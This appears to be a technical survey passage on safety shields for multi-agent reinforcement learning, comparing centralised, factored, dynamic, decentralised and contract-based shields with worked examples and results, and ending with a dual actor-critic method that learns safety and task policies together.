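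A program solves the game by working backwards. It marks the rejecting states, then marks any state where every joint action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this second step until it finds no new states to mark. In the six-cell row it stops immediately, because two robots in different cells can always stay where they are.

The corridor robots from the earlier examples can't stop at once, so the program needs more passes for them. Its first pass marks the state with a gap of 0 m and speeds of 1 m/s, because the robots collide even if both brake. The second pass marks the state with a gap of 3 m and speeds of 2 m/s, because even the best joint action leads to the state just marked. The states still unmarked at the end form the largest controlled invariant set of the model.

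The finished shield allows a joint action if it keeps the game in unmarked states. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' actions as possible. If blue stays in cell 3 and orange tries to enter from cell 4, the shield keeps orange in place, and orange receives a penalty of −1, which helps it learn to avoid the blocked action. If the robots drive at each other from cells 3 and 4, stopping both would change two actions, so the shield turns one robot around instead.

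### Factored shields and what they cost

A centralised shield of this kind has to cover all joint states and joint actions. On a map with 100 cells and five actions per robot, two robots have 250,000 combinations of positions and actions, and four robots have more than 60 billion. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not synthesise a centralised shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

They therefore also built factored shields, each of which monitors one part of the map and the agents in it. In the six-cell row, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. To move from cell 4 to cell 3, orange must request to leave the second shield and join the first, and it moves only if both shields allow it. If blue is staying in cell 3, the first shield blocks the move, and orange stays in cell 4 even though the second shield would have allowed it to leave.

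This arrangement is safe only if each shield accounts for the fact that a departing agent might have to stay. No other robot may enter cell 4 until orange has left it. Two robots driving right in cells 2 and 3 therefore can't cross the border in step, because the one behind has to wait. A centralised shield could let both move at once.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both designs with two agents on four grid maps. Agents received a reward of 100 for reaching the target, −1 for each move, −10 for hitting a wall and −30 for colliding. The agents used CQ-learning, in which they act independently except where they have detected conflicts. The table shows averages over ten runs, evaluated after 1,000 training episodes.

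| Map | Fewest possible steps | No shield: reward / steps / collisions | Centralised shield: reward / steps | Factored shields: reward / steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 89.53 / 8.66 / 0.40 | 93.85 / 7.03 | 93.74 / 7.31 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 88.96 / 10.96 / 0.20 | 88.44 / 12.08 | 84.88 / 13.20 |
| MIT | 18 | 30.38 / 42.93 / 0.90 | 73.94 / 28.38 | 37.96 / 29.96 |
| SUNY | 10 | 84.78 / 13.97 / 0.30 | 88.44 / 11.97 | 83.77 / 14.02 |

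Neither kind of shield allowed a collision. The centralised shield also raised reward on three of the four maps, perhaps because blocking unsafe actions made learning more stable. But on the MIT map, agents that learned completely independently and without a shield earned 77.33, more than any method in the table, and had no collisions in evaluation. So part of the shields' advantage on that map is due to unshielded CQ-learning doing so badly. Agents with factored shields earned about half as much there as agents with the centralised shield but took only 1.6 more steps, so waiting at borders can't explain most of the difference.

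Raising the collision penalty was not an adequate substitute for the shield. It did not reliably eliminate collisions for the independent learners, and on the MIT and SUNY maps some agents learned to avoid the penalty by never going to their targets.

Factored shields also worked with four agents in a navigation environment with finely divided positions, where a centralised shield was infeasible. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded MADDPG, a deep-learning method, had about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in another, while the shielded version had none in either. Both versions earned similar reward in the first task, but the unshielded agents earned more in the second, where the agents' paths conflicted far more often.

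### Dynamic shields that merge and split

The delays at borders arise because neighbouring shields do not share information. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) replaces the fixed regions with shields that move with the agents. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next k steps. When agents come close, their shields merge into one that checks their joint action, and when they move apart, the merged shield splits again. If all agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single centralised shield, which requires as much computation as any other centralised shield.

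With known dynamics, the dynamic shields prevented all collisions in tests with 4, 8 and 12 agents. In a task where agents spread out to reach targets, MADDPG with dynamic shields earned a reward of −77 with four agents and −129 with twelve. MADDPG with a collision penalty earned −84 and −141, and averaged 1.3 and 38.2 collisions. A filter built from control barrier functions also prevented all collisions and earned −75 and −138, so the dynamic shields earned more reward than the filter only in the larger team.

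Xiao and colleagues solve the game for only k steps so that they can compute shields fast enough during a run. This lookahead can be too short, as it was for the corridor robots that checked only the next state. Two seconds would also be too short for them. At 7 m, the shield would let both robots hold their speed for a second, because braking afterwards would delay the collision until the third second, which the shield doesn't check. A lookahead of three seconds would be enough here.

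The paper's safety proof shows that each shield keeps the agents safe during its own k-step game, but not that a safe action will be available under the next shield. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) also notes that a k-step lookahead does not guarantee lasting safety.

### Splitting a central shield into local permissions

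All the shields described so far need communication, because they check the agents' proposed actions before the agents take them. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes this requirement by synthesising a centralised shield in advance and then splitting it into a factored mask. The mask lists the permitted actions for each agent, such that every combination of permitted actions is safe.

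For each state, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action. It then tries adding individual actions one at a time, and keeps an action only if all the joint actions it would create are safe. At d = −1, the centralised shield of the six-cell example permits six of the nine joint actions. Starting from (stay, stay), the algorithm can add "left" for blue and "right" for orange. This leaves four joint actions and excludes (left, left) and (right, right), so adjacent robots can no longer move in the same direction at the same time.

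The result depends on where the algorithm starts. If it starts from (right, right), blue may take any action and orange must move right. Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving one agent the right of way. Each local shield must also be able to update its internal state from what its agent observes, without information about the other agents' actions, so the algorithm rejects any addition that would prevent this.

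On the same four grid maps, the centralised shield permitted an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the local shields 22.07. These averages include many states in which the robots are far apart and few joint actions are unsafe. Most of the difference between the shields arises when the robots are close. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, aim to recover the coordinated actions that a factored mask excludes.

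Agents had no violations under either kind of shield. Those with local shields earned less reward than those with a centralised shield on the Pentagon map (82.0 against 89.0 with fixed starting positions, and 80.3 against 88.4 with random ones), but most other differences were small. Unshielded agents earned about as much as those with a centralised shield on most maps, but on the ISR map with fixed starts they had 12.3 violations per 100 test episodes.

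In a task where particles had momentum but observed only their relative positions, agents with local shields earned more reward than those with the centralised shield (80.5 against 70.8 with random starts). *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) suggests that such results may be because a centralised shield decides whether an agent may take an action based on what the others do, which makes the environment look erratic to an agent that learns from its own observations. A local shield always permits the same actions for the same observations.

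### Relying on other agents in a fixed order

Splitting a centralised shield still requires computing it first. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by synthesising each agent's shield separately, in a small model that contains only what that agent observes. But an agent often can't keep itself safe if the other agents may take any action.

Their example is a platoon of cars that must keep every gap between 0 and 200 m. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. A middle car's shield cannot guarantee a safe gap on its own, because the car behind might hit the middle car and bring it to a standstill. Each shield therefore assumes that the car behind will not crash into its car, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The last car's shield needs no such assumption because there is no car behind it.

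In general, the designer puts the agents in an order, and each agent may rely only on guarantees from agents earlier in the order. The order prevents circular reasoning, in which two agents each rely on the other to give way.

Synthesising local shields takes far less computation than synthesising a centralised one. For three cars, two of them controlled by agents, Brorholt and colleagues stopped synthesising a centralised shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum gap from 200 to 50 m, the centralised shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 m range, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and every agent in a ten-car platoon could use a copy of it.

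The agents can also learn one after another when their dependencies form no loop. In the platoon, the front cars learn first because each car has to react to the one ahead. The cars were trained to minimise the sum of the gaps between them over 100 seconds. Shielded cars trained this way reached a total of 26,435, compared with 71,871 for shielded cars that acted at random. The best unshielded policy, trained with MAPPO and a penalty for unsafe steps, reached 16,854 by driving so close together that the cars risked crashing. The difference of about 9,600 doesn't cleanly measure how much performance is lost to safety, because the unshielded policy doesn't satisfy the constraint.

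In a second test, ten connected chemical production units had to avoid overflowing, and the two that supplied consumers also had to avoid running dry. The shielded agents had the lowest cost, 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO policy. Shield synthesis took less than a second.

Brorholt and colleagues wrote the guarantees by hand and describe finding them as an art. Their method also trains each agent to minimise its own cost, so the team's total cost can be higher than necessary.

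### When agents see different things

The 2022 splitting method assumes that all agents receive the same safety-relevant information. Without that assumption, the general problem of finding local shields is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. The 2024 method from Melcer and colleagues always terminates, but it sometimes reports failure even when a shield exists.

An agent must use the same list of allowed actions in all states it cannot tell apart. Suppose two agents each choose between actions A and B. In one state they must choose the same action, in another they must choose different ones, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the algorithm restricts agent 1 to A in both states, agent 2 has no action that is safe in both. If it restricts agent 2 to A instead, agent 1 can choose A in the first state and B in the second. The algorithm therefore has to choose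 the lists for all states together. Melcer and colleagues express this choice as a large logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true.

The hardest test was a dark grid in which agents see only adjacent cells and must move at every step. A flashlight reveals the other agent up to five cells away, but it works for only one step before it has to recharge. The table gives average discounted rewards on the 6 × 6 grid with random starting positions, with violations per 100 episodes in brackets.

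| Recharge setting | Local shields, no memory | Local shields, one past observation | Local shields, two past observations | Centralised shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

The less often the agents can see each other, the more reward they lose under local shields. Memory recovers much of this reward, because an agent that has just seen the other one can move safely for a few steps. But memory also makes synthesis harder. With two past observations, the formula had almost 26 million variables, and splitting the shield took 273 seconds.

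Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each agent a local shield with memory. The designer specifies which sets of states the team may enter next, in sequence or depending on the current state, and a compiler turns this description into the shields. Each shield keeps a list of all the situations the team might be in, given what its agent has observed. In one example, two agents see nothing, so a rule based only on the current observation can't coordinate them. The local shields take them through a fixed sequence of safe positions, and both agents reach their targets.

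Yang and Yoshida compared two general descriptions on random grids. The cautious one requires joint actions that are safe from every state the team might be in, which often means staying put. The permissive one treats each combination of observations separately. These are the results for agents that choose at random among their permitted actions, on 4 × 4 grids with nine obstacles:

| Agents | How far each can see | Reached targets, no shield | Reached targets, cautious | Reached targets, permissive | Shield failure, permissive |
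|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 27.3% | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 27.3% | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | nothing | 27.3% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 3.1% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 3.1% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Without a shield, 72.7% of runs with two agents and 96.9% of runs with three ended in a collision, while no run with either shield did. Yang and Yoshida separately count shield failures, in which a shield could find no action that was sure to be safe. That is reasonable on a grid where a run can simply end, but a drone in flight would still have to act. Melcer and colleagues' method instead requires at least one safe action for every observation, and reports failure before the agents start if it can't meet that requirement.

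### The model behind the guarantee

Every guarantee in this section holds for a model, and applies to the real environment only if the model is correct. In the six-cell row, for example, the rule permits (right, right) when blue is directly to the left of orange, because both robots move and d stays at −1. But if orange is in cell 6 and a robot that drives into the wall stays where it is, blue moves from cell 5 into cell 6 and hits orange. A model that contains only distances and assumes that every move succeeds allows this collision.

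The designer can correct the error by adding absolute positions, which makes the game larger, or by assuming that any move may fail. The second correction keeps the model small but also blocks (right, right) and (left, left) in the middle of the row, where they are harmless. Melcer and colleagues report in their 2022 paper that they wrote several versions of their models with subtle but serious bugs before they had accurate ones.

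Their 2024 paper gives two conditions under which a model is safe to use. Every transition that can happen in the real environment must have a counterpart in the model, and every unsafe real state must correspond to an unsafe state of the model. A designer can meet both conditions and still simplify the model a great deal, for example by treating all distances of ten cells or more as one state. But if the model is simplified too much, for example by treating all distances of two cells or more as one state, the algorithm may not find a shield.

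Even a simplified model can be large. Melcer and colleagues synthesised a centralised shield for two robots on a grid using only the robots' relative positions, and it had 71,130 states before they removed redundant ones. Adding momentum to the model raised the number to 170,348.

Learning the model from data weakens the guarantee. Xiao and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the agents' next positions and built their dynamic shields on its predictions. They report safety of more than 90% with up to eight agents, apparently measured as the share of time steps without a collision. At 90%, a run of 25 steps would average 2.5 steps with collisions. They do not establish how prediction errors accumulate over the k steps of lookahead. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis learn the shield itself, without being given a model or safety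 rule, for teams in which every agent sees the full state.

For a single agent, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range for each transition probability from samples and builds a shield for the worst case within those ranges. With high confidence, this keeps the probability of satisfying the safety rule above a chosen threshold. The shield becomes less restrictive with more samples. A direct extension to teams would need such estimates for every joint action.

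## Recovering lost reward with contracts between agents

Local masks let agents act without communicating but can exclude the best safe joint action. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli try to recover it by letting agents rely on promises from their teammates.

Their smallest example has two agents that each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe. Suppose the team's reward is 1 for (0, 0), 2 for (0, 1) and 3 for (1, 0). If each agent's permitted actions must be safe whatever its teammate does, neither agent may play 1, because the other might play 1. That leaves only (0, 0), so the team gets a reward of 1 instead of the 3 it could safely get from (1, 0).

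Suppose agent 2 promises always to play 0. Agent 1 can then safely play either action, and the team can earn 3. If agent 1 makes the promise instead, the team can earn at most 2. Both promises are equally safe, so the choice between them depends only on reward.

The masks that Melcer and colleagues split from a centralised shield are less strict, because each agent's list has to be safe only against the actions on the other agents' lists. If their algorithm started from (0, 0) and considered agent 1 first, it would permit both actions for agent 1 and only 0 for agent 2, which is the mask that the better promise produces. If it considered agent 2 first, it would lose (1, 0). The algorithm makes this choice arbitrarily, whereas contracts let the team base it on reward.

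### From promises to masks

A contract here is a tuple of promises φ₁, …, φₙ, one for each agent. Each promise is a rule in linear temporal logic that a run can break only at a definite step, such as "always play 0". Together the promises must imply the global safety rule Φ:

$$\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi_n\;\Rightarrow\;\Phi.$$

In the example, agent 2 promises to play 0 and agent 1 promises nothing. That is enough to rule out (1, 1).

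To check a contract, a program solves a game as in ordinary shield synthesis, with one automaton for each promise. It starts with W as the set of all combined states of the environment and the automata, and repeatedly replaces W with

$$T(W)=\{x:\ \text{no promise is broken in }x,\ \text{and some non-empty } R_1\times\dots\times R_n \text{ leads only into } W\}.$$

Rᵢ is a list of actions for agent i. Every joint action formed from these lists must lead to a state in W, whatever the environment does. Because the model is finite, the set eventually stops shrinking. The program certifies the contract if the promises imply Φ and the final set contains the starting state.

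For each state in that set, the program selects one suitable product of lists and gives each agent its own list as a mask. If several products qualify, it selects the one with the most permitted actions, summed over all agents. Safety follows by induction because the run starts inside the set and every combination of permitted actions keeps it there.

A single safe joint action is a product in which each agent's list contains one action. The final set therefore contains every state that a centralised shield for the same promises would keep. Any further loss of reward comes from excluding safe joint actions that do not fit into the chosen product. In the two-agent example, three joint actions are safe, but a mask can cover at most two of them.

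As with other local shields, each agent must be able to work out its current list from its own observations, though here it also uses the active contract.

### When agents rely on each other in a circle

In the two-agent example, only agent 1 relies on a promise. Agent 2 can play 0 no matter what agent 1 does, so the ordered guarantees of Brorholt and colleagues would also recover the lost action.

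An order does not help in level-based foraging, one of the tasks that Adalat and colleagues test. Two agents on a 5 × 5 grid have to collect a food item that neither can lift alone, so both must stand beside it and choose "load" at the same step. The safety rule forbids failed loads, so each agent may load only if the other does.

Circular reliance of this kind can lead to false conclusions. Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* examines the simplest circular rule, which concludes that p and q both hold if one system guarantees p assuming q and another guarantees q assuming p. This rule fails if p and q are both "the robots never collide" and the robots can drive anywhere they like. Each robot trivially guarantees that there is no collision, assuming that there is no collision, but the robots can still collide.

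*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two small programs to show that circular promises work under certain conditions. One program repeatedly copies the variable d into c, the other copies c into d, and both variables start at 0. Each program promises that its variable will stay at 0 until after the other variable has changed. Both variables then stay at 0 forever, because for either to change, one program would have to break its promise first, while the other was still keeping its own. The argument fails if each program instead promises that its variable will eventually be 1, assuming that the other variable eventually will be. The programs satisfy these conditional promises too, but neither variable ever changes. There is no definite step at which a program breaks a promise that something will eventually happen, which is why contracts for shielding contain only safety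 rules.

This argument is not enough for the foraging agents, because each relies on what the other does at the same step. Adalat and colleagues therefore certify all the promises together. When both agents are beside the food, a mask that allows only "load" for each of them is safe, because the only possible joint action is for both to load, which succeeds. Checking either agent alone, against every action its teammate might take, would reject that mask.

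Maier proves that, for any sufficiently rich set of properties, a circular rule that checks each component separately can't be both sound and complete, so it must either allow some false conclusions or reject some true ones. Certifying the whole contract at once avoids this problem, but it requires the joint state space, which Brorholt and colleagues' separate shields don't need. The agents can then act locally, but only after a central computation.

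### Choosing among safe contracts by reward

A certified contract may still make the task impossible. In the foraging task, each agent has six actions, including "load". When both agents are beside the food, a safe product of their action lists either contains only the joint action (load, load) or excludes "load" entirely. Excluding it permits up to 5 × 5 = 25 joint actions. If the promises only repeat the rule against failed loads, the program selects the product with more actions, and the agents never collect the food. A stricter contract that requires them to load once both are ready permits only (load, load) in that state, which earns the reward.

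The program therefore generates many candidate contracts before training and keeps the certified ones in a library. During training, a bandit algorithm chooses among them. Such an algorithm repeatedly picks from several options whose payoffs it has to learn, and balances trying uncertain options against using those that have paid well. The agents train for a block of 5 or 10 episodes under one contract, and the bandit records the team's average reward. After it has tried every contract once, it picks the contract C with the highest value of

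$$\hat\mu_C+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+\max\{1,N\})}{N_C}}.$$

Here μ̂ is the average reward under the contract, N_C is the number of blocks that have used it, and N is the sum of these counts over all contracts. The weight β sets how strongly the bandit favours contracts it has rarely used. After each block, the bandit multiplies all earlier counts and reward totals by 0.95, because results from less trained policies become less relevant over time.

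All agents must switch contracts together, and only between episodes. If each agent in the two-agent example acts as if the other had promised to play 0, both may play 1. Switching mid-episode can also fail because the current state may lie outside the set that the new contract covers. The agents therefore have to communicate between blocks of training, but they don't need to while they act.

Adalat and colleagues prove that this method can recover all the reward lost to restrictive masks if the library contains a sufficiently permissive contract. Let π* be a deterministic joint policy with the highest reward among all safe policies. If a contract in the library permits every action π* takes in the states it reaches, then the best reward available under the library equals the reward of π*. This holds because every policy that follows a certified contract is safe, so none can earn more reward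 than π*, and π* is one of the policies available.

The condition is hard to meet. In principle, a contract with sufficiently detailed promises could permit exactly the action that π* takes in each state. But finding that contract would amount to solving the task before training begins. The experiments use much simpler promises, with at most one operator, such as "always", applied to a basic statement.

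Even if the library contains a suitable contract, the bandit may not settle on it, and the agents may not learn π*. Adalat and colleagues set β to 1 in every task except foraging. With β at 1, a contract that the bandit has used for one block and then left unused for 100 gets a bonus of about 23. A train in the train task earns only 5 for arriving, so the bandit will keep returning to poor contracts. They set β to 0 for foraging to avoid this, but then a good contract that scored badly while the policies were still untrained may never be tried again.

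### Keeping the doors open in Pressure Plate

The Pressure Plate task shows what a useful contract looks like. A runner has to pass through two doors on a 7 × 4 grid to reach a goal. Each door is open only while another agent, its holder, stands on the matching plate. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until the team reaches the goal:

$$\Phi=\Box\bigwedge_{k=1}^{2}\big((\neg Z\wedge(I_k\vee A_k))\rightarrow B_k\big).$$

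Z means that the team has reached the goal. I_k means that the runner is in door k, A_k means that it is beyond door k, and B_k means that it can still get back to the near side.

If the holders may do anything, the runner can't safely enter the first door, because the holder might then step off the plate and the door would close behind the runner. The ordinary shield in the experiments therefore keeps the runner out of both doors. It prevents every violation, but the runner can never reach the goal and earn its bonus of 10.

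The contract is ⟨□H₁, □H₂, Φ⟩, where H_k means that holder k has not left its plate before the team reaches the goal. Once a holder is on its plate, its mask excludes any move off the plate. The runner's mask can then include the move through the open door.

The holders don't promise to step on the plates, because a promise to do something eventually is not a safety rule. They learn to go to the plates because they earn reward for moving closer to them. If they never step on the plates, the runner waits safely outside the door but doesn't reach the goal. The contract reduces the holders' reward little here because they have nothing else to do. In a warehouse where they also had deliveries to make, standing still would take time they could spend earning reward.

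### Results on six tasks

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithm variants on six tasks, each with two or three learning agents. Eight variants had no shield, five had an ordinary or centralised shield, and two used contracts. Each variant ran for a million steps with three random seeds.

| Task | Safety rule | Contracts checked | Certified | Stricter than the rule | Ordinary factored shield |
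|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | keep each gap within its limits | 12,001 | 22 | 1 | exists |
| Connector | keep other agents' reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | 1 | does not exist |
| Flatland | trains never deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | 2 | exists |
| Level-based foraging | no failed loads | 4,097 | 390 | 1 | exists |
| Pressure Plate | the runner can always go back | 2 | 1 | 1 | does not exist |
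| RWARE (warehouse) | empty robots don't block robots delivering shelves | 1,369 | 16 | 0 | does not exist |

Nearly all the certified contracts only restate the safety rule or divide it among the agents. In foraging, only one of the 390 requires anything more, and the rule alone never leads the agents to load. In the warehouse, no certified contract requires more than the rule, so the benefit there comes from certifying the robots together.

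Three of the tasks have no ordinary factored shield, which would require each agent to stay safe whatever its teammate does. In Connector, for example, an agent can't force another off its reserved route. Masks like those from Melcer and colleagues' splitting method would still exist in these tasks, because a certified contract proves that the agents have a safe joint action in every state they can reach, and the method always keeps at least one such action. None of the 15 variants uses this method, so the experiments don't measure how much contracts would increase its reward.

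Agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary factored shields wherever those shields could run. Their reward approached that of Shielded-Joint-PPO, in which one network chooses the actions of all agents. The paper reports rewards only as learning curves and gives no table of final values. In foraging, the advantage follows from the safety rule. The ordinary shield never lets an agent load, because its teammate might not load at the same step, so the shielded agents earn nothing and any contract that lets them collect the food does better.

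Two of the unshielded variants use Lagrange multipliers with a cost limit of zero. These are weak baselines because their multipliers can only grow.

Choosing contracts added little to training time. In the four tasks where both versions ran, the policy-gradient learner IPPO trained in 0.73 to 1.04 hours with contracts and 0.77 to 1.06 hours with ordinary shields. These times don't include building the library.

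### The cost of finding a contract

The number of possible contracts grows exponentially with the number of agents. The warehouse search covered 1,369 contracts, or 37², which would fit 37 possible promises for each of the two robots. Four such robots would have almost 1.9 million. In Car Platoon, Connector, Flatland and foraging, the search stopped one candidate past a preset limit of 12,000 or 4,096. The libraries may therefore lack good contracts, even among those with simple promises. If they do, the theorem on recovering the best safe policy does not apply. In Pressure Plate the limit was one candidate, and the bandit had only one certified contract to choose.

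The program has to solve a game over the joint state space to certify each candidate. Pressure Plate has 28 cells, so three agents have up to 21,952 arrangements, not counting doors and promises. A fourth agent would multiply that by 28. The Car Platoon task had three cars, gaps of up to 20 m and speeds between 0 and 2 m/s. This task is far smaller than the ten-car platoon that Brorholt and colleagues handled with copies of one local shield.

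Like other shields, the method needs an accurate finite model. This model must also preserve whether each statement in the promises is true or false. A designer can write such a model directly for a grid, but it is much harder to obtain for drones or cars with continuous positions.

Brorholt and colleagues suggested replacing their handwritten guarantees with ones found by trial and error, for instance with a genetic algorithm. Adalat and colleagues automate the search, but leave finding high-reward contracts without checking every candidate to future work. They also propose contracts with quantitative promises. Dewes and Dimitrova (2025) developed contracts in *Contract-Based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* that measure how well a team meets its requirements and coordinate the agents to achieve the best value, whatever their surroundings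 do. In a reinforcement-learning team, such contracts could add performance to the search criteria before training, when the current method checks only safety.

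## Learning a safety policy alongside a task policy: multi-agent dual actor-critic

Shields and contracts usually need a model of the environment and a program that solves a game on that model before training. As the agents in Li and Azizan's method learn the task, they also learn where they can stay safe. Each agent has two policies. Its safety policy is trained only to prevent violations. Its task policy is trained to increase reward, but only through actions after which the safety policies could still keep the whole team safe.

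The method has two versions. Multi-agent dual policy iteration is an exact procedure for finite games with deterministic transitions, in which every agent sees the full state. Li and Azizan prove that it converges. Multi-agent dual actor-critic (MADAC) approximates this procedure with neural networks and learns from experience without a given model, but the convergence proof doesn't cover it.

### Scoring the safety policies

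The score of a joint safety policy πₕ from a starting state x is the discounted constraint-value function

$$V(x;\pi_h)=\sup_{t\ge 0}\;\gamma_h^{\,t+1}h(x_t),\qquad x_0=x,$$

where sup means the largest term, or the limit if the terms approach a value without reaching it. With γₕ = 0.9, a violation of size 1 that lies five steps ahead counts as 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

The recursion V(x) = γₕ max{h(x), V(x′)} arrives at this score from any initial guess. Suppose two guesses for the next state's value are a and b. Taking the maximum of each with h(x) can't move them further apart, and multiplying by γₕ then brings them closer together:

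$$\big|\gamma_h\max\{h(x),a\}-\gamma_h\max\{h(x),b\}\big|\;\le\;\gamma_h\,|a-b|.$$

An update with this property is a contraction. With γₕ = 0.9, an estimate that is off by 10 in every state is off by at most 9 after one pass over all states, and by less than 0.1 after 44 passes. Without the discount, the factor is 1 and the error may not shrink.

V is positive if a violation is coming and 0 if the team stays safe forever. Li and Azizan note that their procedure also works with the variant that adds the term (1 − γₕ)h(x), but that variant can have the wrong sign. Suppose a state has h = −20 and its successor has a value of 1 because a violation is coming. With γₕ = 0.9, the state's value is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 1 = −1.1, so the state is wrongly counted as safe.

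Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *λ-Reachability* that, in this variant, a discount factor closer to 1 makes the values more accurate but weakens the contraction that keeps training stable. Their method, which they tested on single humanoid robots, controls accuracy and stability with separate parameters.

### Improving one agent at a time

To improve the safety policies, the team should choose the joint action in each state that leads to the next state with the lowest V. Four agents with ten actions each have 10⁴ = 10,000 joint actions to evaluate per state.

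Li and Azizan avoid this by letting the agents choose in turn, in a random order, as MACPO does. Each agent evaluates its ten actions given the earlier agents' new choices and the later agents' current ones, so four agents need 4 × 10 = 40 evaluations per state. A fifth agent would add ten evaluations but multiply the number of joint actions by ten.

No agent can make the outcome worse, because it can always keep its current action. In every state, the new joint action therefore leads to a next state whose value under the old policy is no higher than that of the next state the old joint action would reach. Applying this at each step shows that the new policy's value is no higher than the old policy's from any starting state. A state with a value of 0 stays at 0, so the known safe set, the states with V(x; πₕ) ≤ 0, never shrinks. Since there are finitely many policies, the values eventually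 stop changing.

The policies may keep changing after that, because all actions that preserve safety tie at 0. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which analyses the same one-at-a-time update for additive costs, breaks ties by having an agent keep its current action. Without this rule, the policies may cycle, although their costs still converge.

### Seeking reward inside the known safe set

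Inside the known safe set, the agents have some freedom to pursue reward. Given the other agents' actions u₋ᵢ, agent i may take any action from its invariant action set:

$$\mathcal U_i(x,u_{-i})=\{u_i:\;V(f(x,(u_i,u_{-i}));\pi_h)\le 0\}.$$

The permitted actions are those after which the team could switch to its safety policies and stay safe forever. Better safety policies can recover from more states, so they permit more actions and often allow more reward.

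The procedure repeats these steps:

1. The agents improve their safety policies, one agent at a time.
2. In every state outside the previous known safe set, the task policies copy the safety policies.
3. The procedure computes the new known safe set from the latest safety values.
4. In each state of that set, the agents take turns in random order. Each one picks the action in its invariant action set that gives the highest immediate reward plus discounted future reward.

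The known safe set is empty at the start, so the task policies begin as copies of the safety policies. Suppose the corridor robots are 7 m apart and their safety policies make both brake. The task policies then start with both robots braking, and the robots take turns choosing an action. Robot 1 goes first. It may brake or hold its speed because robot 2 is braking, and it holds because that brings more reward. Robot 2 must now brake, because the robots would collide if both held their speed.

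Taking turns also ensures that every agent always has a permitted action. In a state that was already in the known safe set, the old joint action led to a state with a value of 0. Safety values never rise, so the first agent can keep its old action. Any permitted action it chooses keeps the joint action safe, so the second agent can keep its old action too, and the same holds for every later agent. In states that have just entered the set, the task policies start as copies of the safety policies, which provide a safe joint action.

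Every joint action chosen this way leads to a state in the known safe set, so a team that starts in the set never leaves it. Unlike factored masks, invariant action sets depend on what the other agents do. The agents don't need to communicate after training, but they all need to see the full state.

Outside the known safe set, the agents have no action that is known to be safe. Copying the safety policies there limits the violation and, where possible, brings the team back into the set. If the procedure never finds safe states, the task policies remain copies of the safety policies.

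Li and Azizan consider it reasonable in finite games to learn the safe set first and only then optimise reward inside it, but they expect this to work badly with neural networks. A safety estimate learned from states visited by cautious policies can be wrong in the states that a reward-seeking policy visits.

### What a generalised Nash equilibrium guarantees

The safety policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can improve V by changing only its own policy. The task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's permitted choices also depend on what the others do. No agent can then raise the team's reward by switching alone to another permitted action, but the team might still do better by changing together.

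In the corridor, suppose the team earns a reward of 3 if robot 1 holds its speed for one more second and 1 if robot 2 does, and that both brake afterwards. If robot 1 chooses first, the team earns 3. If robot 2 chooses first, it holds its speed, robot 1 has to brake, and the team earns 1. Later rounds can't correct this, even if robot 1 goes first in all of them, because robot 1 may not hold its speed while robot 2 is holding, and robot 2 would reduce the team's reward by 1 if it braked. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, make the same point with two delivery robots at a narrow corridor, one of which carries an urgent package. The shared constraint rules out a collision but doesn't determine which robot should yield.

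The same weakness can also reduce safety. Suppose two robots carry a beam towards a pillar, and each can go straight or turn. The table shows the value of h after their joint action, and we assume h keeps this value for the rest of the run.

| | Robot 2 goes straight | Robot 2 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes straight | 1 | 2 |
| Robot 1 turns | 2 | −1 |

If both robots turn, they clear the pillar. If both go straight, the beam hits it, and if only one turns, the beam twists and hits it harder. Suppose the safety policies start with both robots going straight. Turning alone would raise h from 1 to 2, so each robot's update keeps it going straight. The procedure has converged, and the robots hit the pillar in every run. Evaluating all four joint actions would find the safe one, and the one-at-a-time update also uses four evaluations here.

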